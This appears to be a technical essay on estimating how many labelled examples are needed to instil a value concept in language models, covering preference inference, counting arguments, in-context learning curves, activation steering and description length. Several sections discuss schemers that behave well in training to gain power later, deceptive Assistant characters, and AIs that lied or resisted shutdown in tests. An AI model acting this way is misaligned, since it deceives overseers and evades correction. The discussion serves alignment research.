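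Pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write, so it may favour a concept that predicts annotators' opinions over the intended one. The best reply is that a model can use a concept to predict text without acting on it. If fine-tuning selects among characters, as in the persona selection model, the risk depends on how many characters decide what to do by predicting an annotator's opinion. Few people in books or on websites do this, while a great many tell the truth because they think they should. Translating between the model's concepts and human ones should also be easy on everyday subjects, where the model learned its concepts from human descriptions. But flatterers are common in text too, and they would fit the annotators' mistakes nearly as well as a perfect simulator would. The reply is weakest for cases that no human author has understood.

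### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If a man on a diet eats a second slice of cake, he may want the cake more than he wants to lose weight, or he may want to lose weight but have poor self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is much worse than this example suggests.

They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The resulting behaviour is the *policy* π, so π = p(R). An observer who knows π for every situation still has to infer p and R from it.

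A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the person's policy π. So whatever an AI does to serve the person, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the greatest possible loss.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair (p, R) that the shortest computer program can generate. But some absurd pairs have very short programs, given π:

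- a planner that produces π regardless, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function negated

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much simpler than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, someone who competently seeks health behaves exactly like someone who seeks illness and gets every decision backwards. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite.

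Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which no amount of observation can supply.

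The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The true planner-reward pair is surely complex, but so is π, and the shortest program for π might compute the person's real reward and planner. A similar argument would also count against physics, because one could replace the laws of nature with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This criticism doesn't affect the negation argument, because even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its opposite is only a few bits more complex.

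A better reply for language models is that their prior is learned from human text, so it favours more than simplicity. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared normative assumptions. Sentences such as "I wish I'd never started smoking" express these assumptions, and a model has to learn the assumptions to predict the sentences. Strictly, writing is more behaviour, and the absurd planner-reward pairs fit it as well as they fit any other behaviour. The trainer still has to decide to aim for the concept people express with "wanted" and "regretted". That decision is itself a normative assumption, but pretraining makes it easy to state.

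Preference labels also quickly make the opposite of the target concept improbable, because the two disagree on every pair of replies. If they start out equally likely and 20% of labels are wrong, about six labels bring the opposite's probability below 1%. This assumes the annotators are trying to mark the better reply, not the worse one.

### Many concepts under one name

Armstrong and Mindermann also collect evidence that people's judgements about values and rationality vary. American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Participants in another study disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey also affects what people say about their own values. So "human values" may refer to many concepts that agree on ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones,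 such as whether an assistant may keep a painful truth from a dying patient.

This variety doesn't add to the number of labels needed if the trainer would accept any version in the family, because the versions' prior probabilities can be added together. If the trainer cares which version is selected, many more labels are needed. When two versions start out equally probable and disagree on one pair in 10,000, it takes about 55,000 random labels, with the usual 20% error rate, to make one of them 99% probable.

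Carlsmith doubts that so much precision is necessary. A program that recognises cats can be useful without matching human judgement on every picture, and people wouldn't all agree about every picture. He makes an exception for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, because even slightly wrong values could lead to a world with almost nothing people care about. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. The training target would then concern the AI's actions, and more versions of it would be acceptable.

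Strong optimisation also changes how often the versions disagree. Versions that disagree in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000 may disagree constantly if an AI searches for whatever scores highest on its own version, because similar concepts tend to differ most in extreme cases. A count of examples based on ordinary conversations then no longer applies.

### Deceptive characters in the text

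Science fiction and essays about AI risk describe many AIs that lie to their makers. The Assistant is an AI, so fine-tuning could select one of these characters. An Assistant that only pretends to be aligned would be the hardest to remove. If it gives the same answers in training as an aligned one, no label separates the two, and fine-tuning leaves the odds between them as they were in the pretrained model.

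Pretraining text can be evidence against hidden deception. An author who introduces a treacherous AI usually reveals the treachery before the end of the story. If a deceptive AI would take each opportunity to betray people with probability 5%, then a story in which an AI passes up 100 opportunities provides about 7.4 bits of evidence that it is honest. One commenter on a proposal to add such stories to pretraining argued that an AI that waits until it is certain nobody is testing it would behave well in every scene an author could write. Another replied that waiting is risky because detection methods improve and rival AIs might act first, so stories set long after an AI's release would still be evidence against deception. Researchers have begun to test how much changing the mix of AI characters in pretraining text affects a model.

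Most characters in the text are people, however, and an Assistant may draw more on librarians and doctors than on fictional robots. Carlsmith notes that AIs that deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, or because they had shifted to another recognisable persona. When he wrote, he had not seen especially worrying cases of AIs going rogue to pursue alien long-term goals. That pattern fits a prior learned from human text, although many recognisable characters in human text are villains.

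### What counting arguments count

Another argument for expecting deception doesn't depend on stories. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later and pursue some goal of its own. According to the *counting argument*, which Carlsmith describes in *Scheming AIs*, a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate scheming, whereas a model that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal. Schemers would therefore outnumber other models among the possible models that score highly, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

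The strict version of this argument assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model. Carlsmith doubts this. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows which food he prefers, that ratio is only weak evidence about where he had dinner. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. This version uses no definite distribution, and he calls it unprincipled.

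He also points out that even an enormous ratio can amount to a modest number of bits. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent halved the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would make up the difference. But if schemers get all the labels right, the labels can't supply those 100 bits, which would have to come from some other disadvantage of scheming, such as the extra reasoning it requires.

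Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, yet such networks do generalise. Networks can also fail to generalise, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly but do little better than chance on new data.

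Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" would make every event 50% likely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

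The essay's addition example gives equal weight to every function, meaning every complete table of inputs and outputs. Commenters objected that it should count parameter settings or programs instead, because more of them implement a simple function than a complex one. Among programs of exactly 100 bits, a rule that takes 20 bits to write leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs implement it, while a list of memorised answers that takes 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only 2^10 programs do. Weighting programs equally therefore favours the simple rule by 2^70 to 1, and the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise.

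This preserves counting as a method, but a defender now has to estimate how many parameter settings lead to each goal, because the number of possible goals no longer matters by itself. One commenter maintained that, under any reasonable weighting, most of the solutions that do well in training generalise in unwanted ways. Another asked why the same argument doesn't rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in other languages after fine-tuning in English. The second commenter also cited a game-playing AI that had learned to run to the right because the coin was always at that end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although the simulated mouse needed about 10% in one of its tasks.

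None of these counts starts from a pretrained network. For a fine-tuned language model, the relevant distribution is how often fine-tuning from its pretrained weights would end at each concept, and nobody has calculated it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) limits the general form of the argument to cases "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. A high prior for the intended concept would be such a reason, so a counting argument can't show that the prior is low.

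### Predictions about the examples

The positions differ in how many examples they imply a trainer needs, and even more in which kind.

| Position | Number of examples | Examples that help |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a cheap pointer to the intended concept | From about fifty to a few thousand | Ordinary cases with mostly correct labels |
| Approval fits the labels better than goodness | Extra labels from the same annotators eventually do harm | Cases that fool annotators, where the trainer knows the right answer |
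| Behaviour doesn't determine preferences (Armstrong and Mindermann) | No number of observed actions is enough | Judgements about which actions were mistakes |
| "Human values" covers many concepts | More as the disagreements get rarer | Unusual cases, chosen deliberately |
| A deceptive character or schemer gives the right answers in training | No number of ordinary labels is enough | Cases where it believes that nobody is checking |
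| Training favours solutions that generalise well (Belrose and Pope) | About as many as for other skills | Varied demonstrations of the wanted behaviour |

A trainer could test the approval position by adding labels from the same annotators and checking which replies the model prefers in the cases that fool them. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the number of labels needed before the model prefers the misleading replies would also reveal the prior odds. If such cases made up 1% of pairs and annotators got 80% of them wrong, a switch after about 830 labels would mean that the prior favoured goodness over approval by about ten bits, compared with only about one bit for a switch after 80 labels.

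## Estimating prior mass from in-context learning

Researchers can also put labelled examples in a model's prompt, instead of training it, and look for the point at which it switches concepts. They can then run thousands of trials on the same model with different numbers of examples. If in-context learning works roughly like Bayes' rule over hidden concepts, as Xie and colleagues proposed, the way the answers change as examples are added should show how probable the concept was before the first example.

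### Reading a prior from a learning curve

The researcher collects questions to which the concept gives a definite yes or no, puts N of them in the prompt with the concept's answers, and adds one more question without an answer. The researcher then measures the probability that the model's next word is the concept's answer to that question. Averaging this probability over many random choices of questions gives one point on a learning curve, and repeating the process with other values of N gives the rest.

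Suppose, with invented figures, that the average is 1.5% with no examples, 5.9% after four, 20% after eight, 50% after twelve and 80% after sixteen. As odds, these are about 1:64, 1:16, 1:4, 1:1 and 4:1. The log odds in bits are −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2, which lie on a straight line. The line starts at the log prior odds, −6 bits, and its slope is the evidence per example, half a bit. Plotted as probabilities, the same line becomes an S-shaped curve. The method can be tested because a line fitted to the results from the first eight examples predicts that the average will reach 50% after twelve.

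The straight line assumes that a model always answers exactly as its current concept requires. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, drop this assumption. They apply Bayes' rule n times, treating all examples as equally informative. For one concept and its alternatives, the probability of the next example is then

(ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn))

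where

- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the concept and of the alternatives,
- P₁ is the probability that the concept gives to its own examples,
- P₂ is the probability that the alternatives give to those same examples, and
- K is the *efficiency*, which sets how much each example counts. At K = 1 each example produces one full Bayesian update, and at K = 0.1 it takes ten examples to produce one.

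The evidence per example is K × log2(P₁/P₂) bits.

The choice of formula affects the estimated prior. Suppose the concept has a prior of 1%, with P₁ = 0.98 and P₂ = 0.05. With no examples in the prompt, the model gives the concept's answer 5.9% of the time, mostly because the alternatives produce the same answer by chance. The straight-line method would estimate the log prior odds at −4.0 bits, but the true value is −6.6 bits. For improbable concepts, nearly all the early matching answers are chance matches like these, so the estimate has to come from where the curve turns upward and how steeply it rises.

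### A check against a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested their formula on artificial documents of the kind Xie and colleagues had devised. Each document came from one of five hidden concepts, each with a true prior of 20%. They trained small networks with between one and sixteen layers, and those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, like the true priors. Longer examples raised the efficiency K, which makes sense because they contain more information.

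This result is encouraging, but the test was not very hard. A method that can recover a prior of 20% may still fail on a concept whose prior is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Longer examples also brought the fitted priors closer to equal, although the true prior never changed, so the estimate depends partly on the format of the examples.

A good fit is also weak evidence that a network is Bayesian. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three curves that contain no prior. When they fitted complete learning curves, all four had errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability, and a logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian one. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest better, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the best alternative. However, a fuller version of the formula, with a separate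 probability for every pair of concepts, had an error of 18.2%, the worst of all. The successful version ties most of these probabilities together, so part of its advantage may come from having fewer quantities to fit.

They then fine-tuned the networks on documents from just one of the five concepts and fitted the curves again. Once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, the prior shifted abruptly to that concept. This is compatible with a Bayesian account, because steadily rising log odds also produce a sudden change in probability. But fine-tuning also lowered the probability that the networks gave to examples of the other four concepts, even when the prompt already contained many such examples. Conditioning would have changed only the weights on the concepts, but fine-tuning also changed how well the networks modelled the concepts.

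Preference training disturbed the curves further. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a network on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. DPO reduced the probability of examples of every concept, including the favoured one, and with enough training all the curves fitted worse. Developers use preference training to instil values, so a prior estimated beforehand may poorly predict what the model does afterwards.

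### Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues also tested seven assistants trained on ordinary text, from the Llama and Gemma families, with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. The examples came from two reasoning benchmarks, questionnaires about three personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most differences between the formulas were again not statistically significant. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the Bayesian formula had an error of about 2% on the questionnaires and 19% on HarmBench.

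This model is available before post-training (Base) and after it (Instruct), so comparing the two can show how post-training changes a prior. The fitted priors for the three traits and for complying with harmful requests were lower in Instruct, but the posterior still approached its maximum with enough examples. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training only lowers the prior of unwanted behaviour and leaves the model as able as before to learn it from a prompt.

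Their fitted values only partly support this. The table's "limit" columns give the probability of the matching answer after unlimited examples, and each range spans the two values fitted for each questionnaire.

| Examples | K, Base | K, Instruct | Limit, Base | Limit, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
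| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| CREAK (true-or-false claims) | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA (four-option logic questions) | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

If post-training had changed only the prior, Base and Instruct would have the same K and the same limit in every row. But on the questionnaires, K fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2, and the limit rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. A limit of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question is not much better than chance, and Base also stayed near chance on both reasoning benchmarks. Its answers got worse as the prompts grew longer, which may explain the low limits. Because Base hardly learned the traits from the prompt, its fitted prior for them is hard to interpret.

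On harmful requests, the limit instead fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Post-training seems to have reduced both the prior and what the model can learn from a prompt here, though the fit is poorest for these examples.

The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that post-training made the three traits less probable at the start, and that enough examples in a prompt still brought them back. The same would presumably apply to a good value concept. If fine-tuning gives it an advantage of some number of bits over its competitors, enough contrary examples could cancel that advantage.

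### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

In Arora and colleagues' formula, every example counts equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let later examples count for less. They used the same three personality traits and added two outlooks, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each of the five had 1,000 statements, paired with the question of whether the model would say them. The answer that matched the trait or outlook was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model that just tends to say yes would not appear to have it.

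They tested the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with up to 128 examples in the prompt, averaging over 100 random sequences at each length. Their formula is

log odds of the trait = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly it weakens. For independent and equally informative labels, Bayes' rule requires α = 0. The exponent comes from earlier measurements, in which a model's surprise at the nth example fell roughly as 1/n^α. Adding up that surprise over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). The formula is therefore Bayesian in adding a prior to the evidence, but the discount on later examples comes from observation.

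At α = 0.5 the total evidence grows with the square root of N. If the first example supplies one bit, four supply two bits and a hundred supply ten, and the hundredth adds only a twentieth of a bit. The trait reaches even odds when the evidence cancels the prior deficit, which takes

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

examples. The next table shows how much the exponent matters if γ is one bit.

| Prior deficit | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
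|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 54 | 400 |
| 50 bits | 50 | 184 | 2,500 |

Doubling the deficit doubles the number of examples at α = 0, multiplies it by about 2.5 at α = 0.25, and quadruples it at α = 0.5. These values of α are illustrative because Bigelow and colleagues do not tabulate their fitted values. The number of examples still depends on the prior only through its logarithm, now raised to a power. If the same discount applied to fine-tuning, which these experiments didn't test, a target with prior mass 2^-1000 would need a million one-bit labels at α = 0.5, instead of the thousand needed at α = 0.

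On the main questionnaires, all the transition points, where a trait reaches even odds, came before 128 examples. This was partly because Bigelow and colleagues chose traits that the models were unlikely to express at first but could take on fully within that number. In Llama 3.1 8B, narcissism took longer than the other four traits. Llama 3.1 70B matched the traits after only a few examples. The models needed many more examples in another test, where they had to learn rotated labels for the tone of financial news, with each label standing for a different one.

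Because later examples add less evidence, the method is also limited in which priors it can measure. At α = 0.5, 128 examples together supply about eleven times as much evidence as the first one, so if γ were one bit, a concept 50 bits behind would show no transition. The researcher would have to estimate its prior from the lower end of the curve, where chance answers obscure the signal.

### Why later examples count for less

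A learner can follow Bayes' rule and still give later examples less weight. Fifty answers to a psychopathy questionnaire provide less evidence than fifty independent facts would, since several of the statements may mean almost the same thing. The answers could also all come from someone playing a part in this one conversation. A learner that allowed for these connections would give the fiftieth answer less weight than the first. In that case α depends on the examples as much as on the model, and a more varied set of examples might have a smaller α.

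Averaging can produce a similar effect. Suppose the model switches to the trait at one particular example in every sequence, but that example falls anywhere from the tenth to the thirtieth. The average then rises gradually over twenty examples, and a curve fitted to it would suggest that each example provides weak evidence, although no single sequence behaved that way. Bigelow and colleagues fitted only averages, and they note that their formula describes averages better than the raw data. They compare this to groups of people whose combined answers can be close to optimal even when the individual answers are not.

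Simpler tasks make it easier to tell a wrong prior from wrong updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models often start with a biased expectation about a coin, and that flips in the prompt outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and departed from it mainly because of a poor prior. This supports the Bayesian account more than the tests by Falck and colleagues, in which several models' forecasts drifted. Chan and Cotterell found a similar pattern for computer programs, where models were overconfident before seeing most of the evidence. If updating is roughly sound and the prior is what varies, learning curves are a reasonable way to measure the prior. However, the coin result may not extend to value concepts, which are far more complicated than a single unknown number.

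### Steering as a change of prior

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues recorded one layer's activity when a question came with the answer that matched a trait, and again when it came with the opposite answer. The average difference between the two gives a direction. They added a multiple m of this direction to the activity while the model answered new questions.

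If a model represents a trait as a direction, moving along it should add a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula becomes

log odds of the trait = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering. Steering moves the start of the learning curve up or down and leaves the evidence from the examples as it was, which is what a change in the prior would do. Suppose α = 0.5, γ is one bit, and the trait starts 10 bits behind, so that it takes 100 examples to reach even odds. Steering worth 5 bits in favour of the trait cuts this to 25, and steering worth 5 bits against it raises it to 225.

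This gives a possible check on an estimated prior. With no examples in the prompt, the trait should reach even odds at a steering strength of −b/a. A researcher could estimate a and b from prompts that contain examples, then test whether steering at −b/a produces even odds on a prompt without examples.

For each model and trait, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four unknowns (a, b, γ and α) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results for those. Their predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, and 0.97 for Gemma. For the transition points, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. The correlation was 0.98 for the larger Llama and 0.96 for the rotated labels. For openness,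 a trait the models already tended to express, it was only 0.87.

These figures are impressive, but they come from holding out steering strengths, not numbers of examples. Every fit used prompts of all 25 lengths, so the test doesn't show that the first ten examples predict the effect of the next hundred. Correlation is also a lenient measure here, because the models answered with near certainty over much of the range, so any curve with the right two plateaus would score well.

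Steering also has a limited range. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held for strengths between about −3 and 3 for the three personality traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilistic outlooks. Beyond that, answers drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may not represent the trait in this way, or that their method of finding the direction failed.

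A direction that shifts answers about psychopathy may also combine several concepts. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the same three personality traits using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate components. In situations new to the model, it became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but it could still work out what other people feel. If callousness and the ability to understand feelings can change separately, a single prior for "psychopathy" averages over parts that fine-tuning might change independently.

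### From personality traits to value concepts

All five of Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires ask a model to describe itself and do not test how it acts. A model could learn from the prompt to predict a narcissist's answers without treating anyone differently when it handles their email. The scenarios Berg and Lulla used come closer to testing conduct, but their study measured the effect of steering, not a learning curve. An estimate relevant to fine-tuning would need examples in which the model does something, such as telling a novelist that the plot makes no sense.

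The fits also compare a trait with everything else a model might express, but a trainer needs the odds of the target concept relative to its nearest competitor. Suppose the target concept favours accurate replies and has a prior of 10%, while a concept that favours welcome replies has 80% and everything else has 10%. If the first two concepts give the same answers on a questionnaire and everything else gives the opposite ones, the accurate answers start with 90% of the probability. The researcher would conclude that the target is 3.2 bits ahead, although it is 3 bits behind the concept that favours welcome replies.

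Separating examples would fix this. The researcher would fit one curve with labels that favour accuracy and another with labels that favour welcome replies, leaving the answers from the empty prompt out of both fits. If those two concepts are the only serious candidates, the starting points inferred from the two curves should be equal and opposite. If they are not, either the formula is wrong or some third concept has a share of the probability. Bigelow and colleagues' test with rotated labels is the closest to this because it compares two definite rules, but those rules disagree on every case.

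The estimate also depends on which model the researcher tests. Bigelow and colleagues used only assistants that developers had already fine-tuned, so their b describes the prior after post-training. Someone about to train a base model needs the prior before post-training, and the fits to Llama 3.1 8B Base show that this can be difficult to estimate. A base model's answers to a long list of questions may reflect its prediction of what kind of document it is completing more than its values. Both studies also used open models that are now well behind the strongest ones, and newer base models may learn from long prompts much more reliably.

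Even a good estimate from prompts might not carry over to fine-tuning. To check, one could fine-tune a model on some labelled examples, refit its learning curve and measure how far the starting point has moved. Arora and colleagues' experiment with the five artificial concepts did essentially this. Larger networks took more fine-tuning to move the prior to the favoured concept, although all the networks had learned from the same documents in equal proportions. In prompts, size seems to have the opposite effect, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama took on a trait after fewer examples than the 8-billion-parameter one. The networks and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a trainer who counted examples in prompts could easily underestimate how many a large model would need in fine-tuning.

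## Estimating prior mass from code length and weight changes

A researcher can also measure fine-tuning directly, by recording each label's surprisal (its negative log probability under the model) just before the model trains on it. Surprisal soon falls when the labels follow a probable concept, but for an improbable one it stays high until training shifts the model's predictions away from the concept it initially favored.

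### Probability as code length

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 suit four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, because each string's length is log2(1/p), where p is its message's probability. No string is the beginning of another, so a receiver always knows where one ends. In any code with this property, the sum of 2^-L over all messages is at most 1, where L is the length of a message's string in bits, so we can treat 2^-L as the message's implied probability. A concept with prior mass 2^-100 takes about 100 bits to describe in the code that matches the prior.

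Nobody knows the code that matches a pretrained model's prior over concepts. *Sequential coding*, also called prequential coding, avoids needing this code by coding the labels instead. Donoway and colleagues explain it with Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the cases, but only Alice has the labels. For each case, both use the model to compute the probability of every possible label. Alice sends the correct label using log2(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the model gave that label, and both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

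In the earlier example, a concept favouring welcome replies started out 1,000 times more probable than the target, which favours accurate replies. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner sees ten separating pairs, all labelled in favour of the accurate reply, and assumes that 20% of labels are wrong.

| Label | Probability the learner gave it | Cost in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
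| 2 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 4.62 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.26 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 2.08 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.63 | 10.59 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 11.58 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 12.14 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 12.52 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 12.86 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 13.19 |

A learner that was certain of the target from the start would still allow for errors, so each label would cost it 0.32 bits, or 3.2 bits in all. The difference between the two totals is 10 bits, which is the logarithm of 1,000. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian learner's costs add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole set of labels:

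total cost − cost under the target = log2(posterior of the target / prior of the target)

Once the posterior is close to 1, the right-hand side is log2(1/p), where p is the target's prior mass. So for an ideal learner, the extra code length of the labels directly measures this prior mass.

### Excess description length

With a real network, nobody knows what the labels would cost under the target. Donoway and colleagues substitute the trained model's average cost per label on new cases from the same source, its *test loss*. Their *excess description length* (EDL) for n labels is

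EDL = sum of the costs during training − n × final test loss

In the worked case, EDL is 13.2 − 10 × 0.32, or about 10 bits. A researcher can calculate it from an ordinary training log and a test set. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss the network could reach, which is usually unknown.

EDL excludes anything the model learns that doesn't help on new cases. If the labels are coin flips and the model predicts each one at even odds, its loss is one bit per label in both training and testing, so its EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues also prove that EDL is never negative on average, provided no training step increases the expected test loss.

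However, a low EDL can mean either that the target had a high prior or that training did not select it. If training in the worked case stopped after four labels, the learner would not yet have selected the target and would still need 1.63 bits to encode each new label. Its EDL would be only 8.96 − 4 × 1.63 ≈ 2.4 bits. The researcher therefore has to check that the trained model gets the separating cases right before taking a low EDL as evidence of a high prior.

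Batches distort the result in the other direction, making the EDL too large. Developers usually update a model after a batch of examples, so every label in a batch is coded at the model's old probabilities. If all ten labels were in one batch, each would take 2.32 bits to code and the EDL would be about 20 bits, twice the correct figure.

Large datasets magnify errors in the measured test loss. With 10,000 labels, an error of 0.001 bits per label shifts the EDL by 10 bits, as much as a thousandfold change in the prior odds would. A few dozen well-chosen separating cases, repeated in many random orders, would probably give a better estimate.

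### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. A model can fail a test before fine-tuning either because it lacks the skill or because the prompt didn't elicit it.

If the model already has the ability, it learns most of what it needs from the first few examples. The total EDL is small, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When the model has to learn something new, EDL per example may rise at first. In one simplified model, a task consists of several separate pieces of knowledge, and each example shows one at random. If there are ten pieces, it takes about 29 examples on average to see them all. Until then the model keeps failing on the pieces it hasn't seen, and each further example becomes more useful as fewer pieces remain.

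Learning the answer format can blur this pattern. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive an exact formula that separates the effects. The average number of bits a model saves on a new case, after seeing some data, equals

information stored about the case + prior repair − decoding loss

*Prior repair* is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about answers. Even data with no information about the case can produce this gain. Suppose a base model gives "yes" and "no" a combined probability of only 0.1. Learning that the answer must be one of the two saves 3.3 bits per label before the model has learned anything about values. *Decoding loss* is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from what it has stored.

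The formula applies to prompts as well as to fine-tuning. Chlon and Huang found that GPT-2 saved at least 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token after fine-tuning on some data than with the same data in its prompt. They attribute the gap to repairs to its prior that the model failed to make from the prompt. When measuring abilities, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer.

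Their companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Some of the figures come from Donoway and colleagues, who used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and a small model called TinyStories. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, the later task changed from teaching to elicitation, and its information threshold fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model has already learned, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

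They also found that small adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and at more than one bit per parameter for teaching. No theory yet explains these thresholds.

An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the information fine-tuning could add by training only a small random subset of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so 1,600 bits were sometimes enough for half of the improvement.

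All these tasks test abilities, where the alternative to the right answer is usually a mistake. With values, a model would probably show the pattern of elicitation for both the target value and its competitors, so measuring a small EDL for the target alone can't show that training would select it.

### The description length of a trained network

Bob can rebuild the trained network from the labels Alice sends, so those labels must contain a description of it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They start from the same sequential code length but subtract the final network's code length for the training labels, not for new ones. They call the difference the *regret* and prove that, on average, it is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

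The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone could give them after seeing the finished weights and working backwards through the training procedure. This condition typically holds if the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network fits badly, or if it memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be recovered from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network. Yang and colleagues also assume that the regret is never negative.

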